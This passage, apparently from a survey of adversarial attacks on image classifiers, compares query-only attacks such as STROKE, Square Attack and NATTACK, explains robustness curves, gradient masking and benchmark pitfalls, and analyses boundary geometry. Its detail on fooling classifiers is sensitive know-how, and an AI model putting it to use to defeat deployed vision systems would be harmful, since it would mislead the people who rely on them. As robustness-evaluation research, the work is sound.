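| Patch-RS | 88.2% | 93.6% | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| IMPACT | 90.0% | 96.4% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| STROKE | 92.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

When Gupta and colleagues reran all three attacks on ResNet-50 under the same conditions at 2%, the order stayed the same, with 98.4% for STROKE, 95.8% for IMPACT and 92.4% for Patch-RS. STROKE and IMPACT averaged a similar number of queries (796 and 839), but STROKE took 0.22 seconds per picture and IMPACT took 22.53. STROKE's advantage over IMPACT is therefore mostly computing time, which matters less to an attacker who pays for each query. IMPACT did better on ResNet-50 when the attack had to produce a chosen class, reaching 57.8% at 2% compared with 43.0% for STROKE.

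On the vision transformer, STROKE's success rate fell slightly when the area doubled. The decline comes from the search or from chance, because a larger area budget can't make a classifier harder to fool. The strokes were also twice as wide, which changed the patterns that the search could produce.

The areas are also only nominal, because STROKE attacks pictures in batches and switches to the second phase when the average area over the batch reaches the threshold. Pictures that already have a wrong label stop gaining strokes but still count towards the average, so the others can well exceed the threshold. For example, if 90 of 100 pictures get a wrong label at 0.5% of their area, the other ten could reach 15.5% each before the average reaches 2%, unless the attack hits its limit on the number of strokes first. The success rate at "2%" may therefore include pictures with a much larger area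 changed, so it is not strictly a point on a curve of misclassification against area.

Area is also hard to compare with other measures of size. A stroke can change a pixel from black to white, so its L-infinity size can be 1. If the stroke and picture colours are both random and evenly distributed, the average squared difference is 1/6 per colour value, or 1/2 per pixel. Changing 2% of the picture, about 1,004 pixels, then gives an L2 size of √502 ≈ 22, more than four times the common budget of 5. STROKE succeeded on every picture against two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, one trained for L2 perturbations up to 3 and the other for L-infinity perturbations up to 4/255. The strokes far exceed both limits, so this result doesn't contradict the robustness that the training was meant to provide.

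## From 2019: measuring misclassification against perturbation size

Researchers have rarely plotted average confidence against the budget for a query-only attack, but they often measure how many images a classifier gets wrong at each budget. Each image contributes one number to this curve, its minimum distance d(x). At a budget ε the height of the curve is

M(ε) = (number of images with d(x) ≤ ε) / (number of images).

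M(0) is the ordinary error rate, and robust accuracy, which many papers plot instead, is 1 − M(ε). An attack's success rate also follows from the curve:

success rate at ε = [M(ε) − M(0)] / [1 − M(0)].

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposes replacing the error rate at one chosen budget with the whole curve of error rate against perturbation size. It also defines a margin curve, which always starts at zero and counts every image whose predicted label can change within the budget, whether or not that label was right.

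They then asked whether the curve's shape depends on the norm. It doesn't for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose the classifier computes the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b and picks a class by its sign. An image with a score of 10 is at an L2 distance of 10/√(3² + 4²) = 2 from the boundary and at an L-infinity distance of 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43. An image with a score of 20 is twice as far away in both norms, so the ratio of the two distances is still 1.4. Because this ratio is the same for every image, the L2 curve is the L-infinity curve stretched horizontally by a factor of 1.4.

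This rule doesn't hold for curved boundaries. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabola. Misclassification jumps from 0 to 100% at size 1 when perturbations are measured in L2, but climbs in steps when they are measured in L-infinity, for the same points and classifier. A gradual rise in one norm therefore doesn't imply a gradual rise in another.

### Computing the curve

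An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as HopSkipJump, gives every point of the curve in one run. It returns a distance for each image, and the curve shows the share of images whose distance is within each budget. If five images have distances of 0, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 3.0, the curve is at 20% for a budget of 0, 40% for 0.5, 60% for 1, 80% for 2 and 100% for 3.

Each run of Square Attack tests a single perturbation budget, so a researcher has to run it again for each point on the curve. With 1,000 images, 20 budgets and up to 10,000 queries per run, this takes up to 200 million queries. An attack that searches for the smallest successful change needs only one run per image, which takes up to 10 million queries with the same limit. Starting with the smallest budget saves some of Square Attack's queries, because an image misclassified at 0.02 needs no runs at larger budgets.

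Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over budgets for each image. If the attack fails at 8 brightness levels, succeeds at 16, fails at 12 and succeeds at 14, the search records 14. This assumes that an attack failing at one budget would also fail at every smaller one. An attack with random steps may fail at 12 by chance even though it would have succeeded at 10, and the search would then never try 10.

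### How one budget misleads

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, are each tested on four images. The minimum distances are 1, 1, 5 and 5 for A, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 for B.

| Budget | A gets wrong | B gets wrong | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | neither |
| 1.5 | 50% | 0% | B |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | A |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | neither |

A researcher who tests only at 1.5 would choose B, and one who tests only at 3 would choose A, even though both measurements are correct. Summary numbers also conflict. The average distance is 3 for A and 2 for B, which favours A, but the smallest budget at which the classifier gets half of the images wrong is 1 for A and 2 for B, which favours B.

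Testing at one budget was nevertheless common. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five reported results for a handful of budgets, and five covered the range thoroughly.

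Risse and colleagues also measured how much this matters for real classifiers by running white-box attacks on small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally and four trained with methods meant to make them robust. The table shows the share of test images that each network got wrong.

| L-infinity budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin penalty and adversarial training | Margin penalty for two norms |
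|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, though only by one point. All three budgets are ordinary choices for CIFAR-10. The researchers who trained these networks optimised them for different perturbation limits, which may explain part of the reordering. However, a reader who saw only one row would not know that the order changes.

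Testing at a few more budgets doesn't remove the problem in principle. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and less robust at every budget in the second. Their construction is artificial, but milder reversals may occur in practice. On two collections of small greyscale images, the curves of networks trained for a budget of 0.1 bend at about 0.1, and training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the perturbation size at which people would test it.

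### What a dip or a plateau reveals

A correct curve of misclassification against perturbation size can never fall, because a perturbation that fits within 0.03 also fits within 0.05. If an attack fools 62% of images at 0.03 and 58% at 0.05, it has missed perturbations at 0.05 that it found at 0.03. STROKE's slight decline on a vision transformer when its area budget doubled was a dip of this kind. Plotting the highest rate reached so far would hide the dip without strengthening the attack, which has probably missed other perturbations as well.

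The curve must also come close to 100% at large sizes. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is right for at most a tenth of the images if there are ten equally common classes. With a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so the curve reaches 100% unless the classifier gives every image the same label.

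Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image. If the curve is still flat at 70% when the perturbation size reaches 0.5, the attack is failing on images it could have turned solid grey. A flat stretch at smaller perturbation sizes can be genuine, however. Classifier A's curve is flat between 1 and 5 because none of its images has a distance in that range.

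### Query-only curves in 2019

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, measured curves for 16 classifiers, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. Their 15 attacks include four that use scores (ZOO, NES, SPSA and NATTACK) and two that use only labels (the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary one). NATTACK searches for a normal distribution around the image such that a random sample from the distribution is likely to fool the classifier. Each run of NES, SPSA or NATTACK could use up to 20,000 queries. Dong and colleagues set NES and SPSA to use 200 queries per gradient estimate, which allows about 100 steps.

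For each CIFAR-10 classifier, the table gives three points on the L-infinity curve: the error without an attack, the perturbation size at which NATTACK causes half the images to be misclassified, and the error at 8/255, or about 0.031. The last column is for BIM, a white-box attack that takes many small steps along the gradient.

| Classifier | Wrong at 0 | Half wrong at (NATTACK) | Wrong at 8/255, NES | SPSA | NATTACK | BIM, white-box |
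|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, ordinary training | 7.4% | 0.002 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepDefense, regularised training | 20.3% | 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD-AT, adversarial training | 12.7% | 0.030 | 34.5% | 38.9% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| TRADES, a form of adversarial training | 15.1% | 0.037 | 33.3% | 35.1% | 44.2% | 43.2% |
| Convex, training with a provable bound | 33.7% | 0.016 | 56.0% | 60.3% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
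| JPEG, compresses each image first | 19.1% | below 0.0005 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| RSE, adds random noise in the network | 13.9% | 0.031 | 20.3% | 21.3% | 51.4% | 76.5% |
| ADP, three networks trained to differ | 5.9% | 0.005 | 87.9% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 87.8% |

Several of these curves cross. Of the eight classifiers, ADP makes the fewest errors on unaltered images, but it misclassifies nearly all of them under NATTACK at 8/255. PGD-AT is slightly more accurate than TRADES without an attack but less accurate at 8/255 under all three query-only attacks, so their curves cross somewhere in between. Under white-box attacks, they cross again between 0.05, where TRADES is more accurate, and 0.15, where PGD-AT is. This second crossing matters less because a change of 0.15, about 38 brightness levels, can do a lot of damage to such a small image.

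Which of two classifiers looks more robust can also depend on the attack. Under NES, RSE looks much more robust than PGD-AT, misclassifying 20.3% of images compared with 34.5%. Under NATTACK the two are level, and under the white-box attack RSE is far worse. NES compares the scores of two almost identical images, and RSE's outputs contain random noise that can hide the difference between those scores.

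The NES curve for RSE suggests that the attack failed, even without the other attacks for comparison. NES needed a budget of 0.293 to make RSE misclassify half of the images, but according to Carlini and colleagues, noise of 0.2 already makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. A classifier is unlikely to recognise pictures that people can't, so NES was probably missing smaller perturbations that would have worked. BIM reached the same error rate with a budget of only 0.018.

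NATTACK's halfway budget is 0.002 for the ordinary network, which is half a brightness level, and less than an eighth of a level for JPEG. Saving the image in an ordinary file would round such small changes away, so these points apply only to an attacker who can send the classifier unrounded numbers.

NATTACK comes within about a point of BIM on PGD-AT, TRADES and Convex. BIM took only 20 steps at each budget, though, and Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on images like these usually take up to 100 or 1,000 steps to converge. The white-box column is therefore probably too low as well, so the close match is weak evidence that 20,000 queries are as good as full access to the model.

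On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues used 1,000 images and again found that classifiers with random elements kept the highest accuracy under query-only attacks in most cases. Their general advice to report whole curves remains more useful than their numbers, which predate Square Attack's publication and the stronger white-box tests that followed. The benchmark's most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are also no longer the best available. In a 2026 comparison on 1,000 images, two newer networks still classified 67.8% correctly at 8/255, whereas TRADES had classified 55.8% correctly at that size under NATTACK.

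### Gradient masking, and three attacks on one classifier

With gradient masking, a classifier can look robust because its gradient is useless to an attacker, even though small harmful perturbations exist. For example, a classifier might first round every element to black (0) or white (1). An element with a value of 0.45 becomes 0, and so does one with 0.449 or 0.451. The slope at 0.45 is therefore zero, so a white-box attack that follows the gradient won't change this element, even though raising it to 0.55 would turn it from black to white.

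Some query-only attacks fail in the same way. NES changes elements by about 0.001 at a time, so it would also measure a slope of zero here. Square Attack with a budget of 0.1 tries 0.35 and 0.55, and the classifier's output at 0.55 reveals the jump. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that estimating gradients from small differences has the same weakness as white-box attacks, while random search doesn't depend on the local slope.

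The tests used a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The L2 budget was 2.0, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white or to change every pixel by about 18 gray levels. One attack was PGD, a white-box method that is almost the same as BIM but starts from a random point within the budget.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy left | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
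| SimBA | scores | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| PGD, 100 random restarts | white-box | 59.8% | 40.2% |
| Square Attack | scores | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The classifier and the budget are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the attacks. A researcher using only PGD, even with 100 restarts, would have put this point on the curve at 40%, less than half the rate Square Attack achieved. SimBA, which like Square Attack doesn't compute a gradient, did worse than PGD, probably because its steps are small and irreversible. Query-only attacks can therefore give misleading results too.

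A white-box attacker can do everything a query-only attacker can, so white-box results should never be worse. Carlini and colleagues treat worse white-box results as strong evidence of gradient masking, and advise looking at the images on which the query-only attack succeeds and the white-box attack fails. The evidence is strong here because PGD had 100 attempts. It is weaker for ADP in Dong and colleagues' benchmark, where NATTACK beat BIM by about ten points, because a white-box attack with more than 20 steps might have matched NATTACK.

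AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, includes Square Attack to guard against such failures. It runs four attacks in sequence. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and increase different losses, and a third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Only the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. AutoAttack has become the standard test for defended classifiers, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank them at one fixed budget per norm.

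### Why a measured curve is a lower bound

An attack may miss some harmful perturbations, but every one it finds does cause a misclassification, so the measured curve can lie below the true curve but not above it. All three results in the table for the MNIST classifier are therefore valid lower bounds, but only the highest is very useful, because it is closest to the true value.

Combining attacks image by image raises the bound. Suppose classifier A's true distances are 1, 1, 5 and 5, and two attacks find the following:

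| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Wrong at budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| Second attack | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 25% |
| Smaller distance for each image | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Reporting the better attack's total would give 25%. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the best result for each image, which gives 50%.

AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks, builds its reference curve in this way from a whole pool of attacks. It then scores each attack by the area between curves. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the formula for classifiers with any starting accuracy. If the classifier starts with no errors, it reduces to

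score = (E − average distance found) / (E − average of the smallest distances),

where E is the budget at which the reference curve reaches 100%, and any distance above E counts as E. In the example E is 5 and the smallest distances average 3. The first attack averages 3.75 and scores 1.25/2 ≈ 0.63. The second averages 3.5, with the 6 counted as 5, and scores 0.75.

A score of 1 means that no other attack in the pool found a smaller perturbation for any image, though smaller ones may exist. If every attack in the pool follows gradients, a classifier with gradient masking could defeat them all, and the best of them would still score close to 1.

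### What the query budget does to the curve

An attacker with more queries finds smaller perturbations, which moves the measured curve to the left. On ImageNet, for example, HopSkipJump's median distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 2.30 after 5,000. At an L2 budget of 5, the same classifier's measured misclassification rate is therefore below 50% with 1,000 queries and above 50% with 5,000.

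For an attack with a fixed perturbation budget, more queries raise the misclassification curve at that budget. The images that a short attack misses are probably those whose smallest harmful perturbation is only a little below the budget. With a budget of 5, many perturbations of size 5 are likely to work if the smallest harmful one has size 1, but few will if it has size 4.8, so the search takes longer. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found in BlackboxBench that images far from the boundary took more queries with many different attacks.

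Carlini and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack has had enough time by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether it succeeds more often. They add that it is not unusual for query-only attacks to require more than 100,000 queries. Most benchmarks set limits of 10,000 or 20,000, which are low by that standard. A curve measured under these limits may be a fairly good description of an attacker who pays for each query, but it is a poor estimate of the minimum distances.

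A label-only attack starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it, so a short run gives misclassification rates that are far too low at small perturbation sizes. Comparing such a run with a score-based attack at 1,000 queries would exaggerate how much hiding the scores protects the classifier.

BlackboxBench covers 29 query-only attacks, far more than Dong and colleagues did, in more than 1,600 combinations of attack, classifier and setting. Its main results are success rates and the average and median number of queries. In a separate analysis of attack budgets, Zheng and colleagues found that score-based attacks with a surrogate model used both queries and perturbation size more efficiently. The best label-only attack, CISA, and the best score-based attack, MCG, both use a surrogate model as well as queries. An evaluator who leaves out surrogates may therefore measure less misclassification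 at a given perturbation size than an attacker with a surrogate could achieve.

Zheng and colleagues also report that a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, resisted query-only attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. However, a success rate within a fixed number of queries doesn't show whether the smallest perturbations that cause misclassification are larger for these models, or whether the attacks only need more queries to find equally small ones.

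The number of images also limits how precisely a curve can measure misclassification. If a classifier gets half of n random images wrong, the standard error of that share is √(0.25/n), which is 5 percentage points for 100 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A difference of two or three points between curves from different sets of 100 images could therefore easily be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues repeated attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, each with one image per class, and concluded that a set of this size reliably reflects an attack's performance.

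### Thirty defended classifiers in 2026

Scionis and colleagues measured full curves for 30 defended classifiers, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They used smallest-change attacks in the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms and in L1, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. They combined several attacks and kept the smallest distance for each image. All the attacks are white-box, and the paper counts both forward passes and the backward passes that compute gradients as "queries", so its budgets of 4,000 to 12,000 are not comparable with a query-only attacker's.

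One pair of CIFAR-10 classifiers behaves much like A and B in the four-image example. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L-infinity perturbations classified 70.3% of images correctly, while a network trained against three norms at once classified 58.9% correctly. A leaderboard at 0.5 would show only this 11-point lead. The second network is more accurate at larger budgets, and slightly ahead on average over the whole range.

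Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten budgets and ranked the classifiers at each. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved at least five places across the budgets, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet classifiers moved at least two. Counting places exaggerates the effect when classifiers perform similarly, as many of these do. On the averaged L2 score, 11 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers are within about six points of one another, so a small change can move one past several others.

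This averaged score is the Defense Optimality Index. It uses the fact that the area under a robust accuracy curve equals the average distance over all images. The index divides a classifier's average distance by that of an imaginary classifier that matches the largest distance any real classifier achieved on each image. For classifiers A and B on the same four images, the largest distances are 2, 2, 5 and 5, which average 3.5. A's own average is 3 and B's is 2, so A scores 3/3.5 ≈ 0.86 and B scores 2/3.5 ≈ 0.57.

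The index doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives weight to every perturbation size up to the largest distance in the comparison. A's higher score comes entirely from the images at distance 5, and B is still preferable for perturbations of size 1.5. Rankings also vary with the norm. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first under L-infinity was in the bottom half under the other three norms.

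The same measurements also test AutoAttack. On one ImageNet classifier with an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 20.3%, while the combined attacks reduced it to 16.8% with 4,000 passes and 15.5% with 12,000. AutoAttack had therefore missed harmful perturbations for about one image in twenty. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average across 13 classifiers that were not used to choose the combination. The combination has no counterpart to Square Attack, and Scionis and colleagues concede that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

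They also suggest a way to save computing time. Suppose an established classifier has been tested with the full 12,000 passes, and a new one already has lower robust accuracy at every budget after only 4,000. More passes can only lower the new classifier's curve, so they conclude that it is less robust and can be rejected at once. This conclusion holds for this set of attacks at these limits, but not for the classifiers' true robustness, because a stronger attack could lower the established classifier's curve too. For example, if the established classifier measures 60% and the new one 40%, a stronger attack might reduce the first to 30% and leave the second at 40%. The MNIST classifier's measured accuracy fell by 43 points when Square Attack replaced PGD.

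## Why a small chosen change succeeds where a larger random one fails

DeepFool, a white-box baseline in the Boundary Attack paper, changed a ResNet-50's label with a median L2 perturbation of 0.11. Random noise of that size almost never changes a label, and even noise ten times larger rarely does. Most of this difference arises because images have many dimensions, so a random direction runs almost parallel to the decision boundary.

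### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance r. Let n be the direction straight towards it, with length 1. If an attacker moves the picture a distance t in another direction v, also of length 1, the picture gets closer to the boundary by t·(v·n). It reaches the boundary when

t = r / (v·n).

An attacker who knows n moves along it, so v·n = 1 and t = r. For a random v in d dimensions, the squares of its d components add up to 1 and no direction is favoured, so each square is 1/d on average. This includes the component along n. The typical size of v·n is therefore about 1/√d, and

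t ≈ r√d.

Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary, and for those the attacker has to go the opposite way. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 elements, and √150,528 ≈ 388. With r = 0.11, a random change needs an L2 size of about 43, or 28 brightness levels per element if spread evenly, compared with an average of 0.07 levels for the chosen change.

A real boundary may curve away before the picture reaches it. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how flat the boundary has to be. They considered an attacker who finds the best perturbation within m randomly chosen dimensions. If the boundary is flat enough, this attacker needs a perturbation of about r√(d/m). Setting m = 1 gives the random direction above, and setting m = d gives the minimum distance, r.

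The flatness condition is strict. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/2R. If r is the minimum distance to the boundary and d is the number of input dimensions, a step in a random direction moves sideways by about r√d before it crosses. The boundary bends by about r²d/2R over that distance, which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/2. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, rd/2 is about 75,000 times the minimum distance. An attacker who can search m dimensions needs a smaller step as m grows, and the theorem's condition loosens in proportion to m.

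Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 pictures each. For m as low as a hundredth of d, the perturbations averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted size. On VGG-19 with ImageNet pictures, an attack confined to 1% of the dimensions needed about 10.4 times the unrestricted perturbation, compared with the predicted 10. These measurements don't cover single random directions, where the formula would hold only if the boundary stayed nearly flat over a much longer distance.

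### What the queries add

A query-only attacker doesn't know n but can test directions one at a time. Suppose n is spread evenly over d directions at right angles to one another, so that its component along each is +1/√d or −1/√d. The attacker takes T steps of size e, each along a new direction, and uses queries to choose the sign that lowers the margin. Each step brings the picture closer to the boundary by e/√d, so it arrives when

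T·e/√d = r, or e = r√d/T.

The steps are at right angles, so the total size is e√T, as in SimBA. Substituting e gives

size = r√(d/T).

This is the formula of Fawzi and colleagues with m = T. If the attacker chose the signs by coin toss, most of the progress would cancel, leaving a net progress of about e√T/√d. The perturbation size needed would then be about r√d for any number of steps. The advantage over random noise therefore comes entirely from the signs, which the attacker learns from the queries.

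| Steps, T | Size needed, as a multiple of r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 388 |
| 100 | 39 |
| 400 | 19 |
| 1,600 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 150,528 | 1 |

An attacker with more queries can take smaller steps and so find a smaller perturbation, but halving the perturbation takes four times as many steps.

Choosing directions that hold more of the gradient also reduces the perturbation needed. If the T directions together hold a share s of the gradient's squared length, the best perturbation along them has size r/√s. When the gradient is spread evenly across all directions, 400 of them hold 0.27% of its squared length, and the size is 19r. If 400 low-frequency waves held 5%, the size would be 4.5r.

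### Comparing the prediction with SimBA

In the linear model, SimBA's step size of 0.2 determines both the number of steps and the final size of the change. With r = 0.11, the picture should reach the boundary after 0.11 × 388/0.2 ≈ 213 steps, at an L2 size of 0.2 × √213 ≈ 2.9. Guo and colleagues measured an average L2 size of 3.98 on a ResNet-50, which corresponds to roughly 400 steps. Under the same model, those figures imply a minimum distance of 3.98/19.4 ≈ 0.21, about twice DeepFool's median.

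Part of the gap comes from assuming that the gradient is spread evenly across its components. If the components follow a normal distribution instead, an average step makes only √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times as much progress, and the prediction rises to 267 steps and a size of 3.3. The comparison is also between an average and a median from different pictures.

The linear model's prediction comes so close partly by luck, because the model fails in two ways. It implies that moving one way or the other along any direction lowers the confidence, but neither way did for 27% of the single-pixel directions that Guo and colleagues sampled. It also assumes that slopes stay constant as the image changes, although one SimBA step is longer than DeepFool's whole perturbation.

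SimBA-DCT's average perturbation size of 3.06 corresponds to about 234 steps, so in the linear model a step along a low-frequency wave makes about 1.7 times as much progress as a step along a single pixel.

### Random changes five and ten times as large

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared chosen and random changes on the same pictures. They computed the gradient once for each picture and looked for the smallest step along it that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, drawn from a ball whose radius was a fixed multiple of that step's length, and counted the picture as fooled if any of them changed its label.

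The networks for the three smaller datasets were trained to tell two classes apart, and the table gives medians over several pairs of classes. For ImageNet, it gives results for standard 1,000-class networks. The percentages cover only test pictures on which the gradient attack had fooled the network.

| Dataset | √d | Fooled at 2 times the attack size | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
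| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 28 | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 52 | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 55 | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 388 | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 388 | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

Random changes five times the size of the attack fooled under 5% of pictures only on CIFAR-10, though GTSRB was close. The ImageNet networks resisted random changes best, as the linear model predicts for the dataset with the most dimensions.

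The model predicts the actual percentages much less accurately. In the model, a random change of size k·r moves a picture towards the boundary by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of k·r/√d. On CIFAR-10 with k = 10, reaching the boundary takes 5.5 standard deviations, so 2,000 tries per picture should fool about 0.003% of pictures, but the measured rate was 40.6%.

A likely reason is that the gradient attack overestimated r because it followed a single direction. If the true distance were 0.63 times the attack size, a flat boundary would give a rate of about 40%. Curved boundaries may also contribute. Either way, the contrast between chosen and random changes is probably larger than the table shows, because the best chosen changes are smaller than those tested.

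### From errors under noise to minimum distance

The same geometry can be used to predict the minimum distance from random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to every element. The noise along n then also has standard deviation σ, and the label changes when it exceeds r. If this happens for a share μ of the noisy pictures, then

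r = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33 and r ≈ 0.23. On CIFAR-10, the noise itself has an L2 size of about 5.5, which is 24 times larger.

For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each picture, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For most pictures, that distance was close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

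This result is consistent with that of Sutton and colleagues because the two groups used noise of different strengths. On CIFAR-10, if the decision boundary is flat, noise 24 times as large as the minimum distance to the boundary crosses it 1% of the time, while noise five times as large practically never does.

The flat-boundary prediction can fail for individual pictures. An ImageNet network labelled a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but it also found an "indri" (a lemur) error at 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, the same noise would cross it about 38% of the time.

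The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a more general result that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy pictures is misclassified, and μ is below one half, then half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. At σ = 0.1, a classifier would have to misclassify fewer than one noisy picture in 3.5 million for the typical noisy picture to be at least 0.5 from the nearest error. The inequality applies to noisy pictures, but a clean picture may be further from the nearest error.

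### Is closeness to the boundary unavoidable?

Guo and colleagues call vulnerability to adversarial examples "likely an inevitability" for classifiers in high-dimensional spaces with most data distributions. They cite two theoretical results from 2018. Both apply to every possible classifier, but each rests on an assumption about the pictures.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension per element and sides of length 1. Suppose the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube. In many dimensions, almost every point of the cube is close to the other half, so the volume further than ε from any wrong label is tiny. If the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as an even spread over the cube, the share of its pictures in that safe volume is at most

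U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The exponent comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a misprint in the original theorem.

For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U = 1, and at most 0.7% of pictures are safe at ε = 1. But pictures from such a class would look like television static. Real classes occupy much less of the cube, and U grows very fast as the volume shrinks. Even slightly restricting every element, to between 0 and 0.985, would limit the class to about 10⁻⁹⁸⁸ of the cube. The theorem would then guarantee nothing below an L2 distance of about 27, which is more than 200 times DeepFool's median.

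Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume for real pictures of seeds and food, and for AI-generated pictures, by fitting a box around each class. The volume was about exp(−λd), with λ averaging between 0.80 and 2.91 depending on the dataset and resolution. Even with λ at 0.80, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for a mean squared change above 0.25 per element, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey. Successful attacks typically need a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The volume estimates are rough because each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, and the team generated the rest by rotating, cropping and filtering them. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to explain the attacks.

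The other theorem, by Alhussein Fawzi and others, avoids this problem. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it, the theorem assumes that a smooth function turns normally distributed random numbers into pictures, so the pictures may occupy very little of the cube. If the function stretches distances by at most a factor L, and a classifier gets 1% of the generated pictures wrong, the Gaussian inequality above implies that half of the pictures are within a distance of 2.33·L of a misclassified picture. This distance is small only if L is small, and real photographs need not come from such a function.

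Later work by Pal and colleagues, summarised by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, shows that a robust classifier can exist if the classes are concentrated in small enough regions that are far enough apart. The box volumes suggest that real classes are concentrated enough, but it is not known whether they are far enough apart.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to small changes more to the data distribution than to the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions does not necessarily make a classifier easier to fool. For example, if each pixel of a small picture becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, a classifier can average each block and give the same answers as before. The number of dimensions grows by a factor of b², but the minimum L2 distance to a misclassified image grows by a factor of b, and the change needed per element stays the same.

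Trained networks do worse than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at four resolutions and measured how large a change a white-box attack needed to make them misclassify 90% of the pictures they had classified correctly. The table converts their results for an ordinary ResNet-50 on food pictures.

| Resolution | Typical change per element, brightness levels | L2 size |
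|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 128 by 128 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 256 by 256 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 400 by 400 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The change per element fell by almost two thirds, while the L2 size more than doubled. Copying pixels would have kept the change per element the same and multiplied the L2 size by 6.25. Whether large pictures are "easier to attack" therefore depends on the measure, although the networks clearly did worse than averaging would have. On the AI-generated pictures, where the task was to name the generator, both measures fell for the same type of network. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

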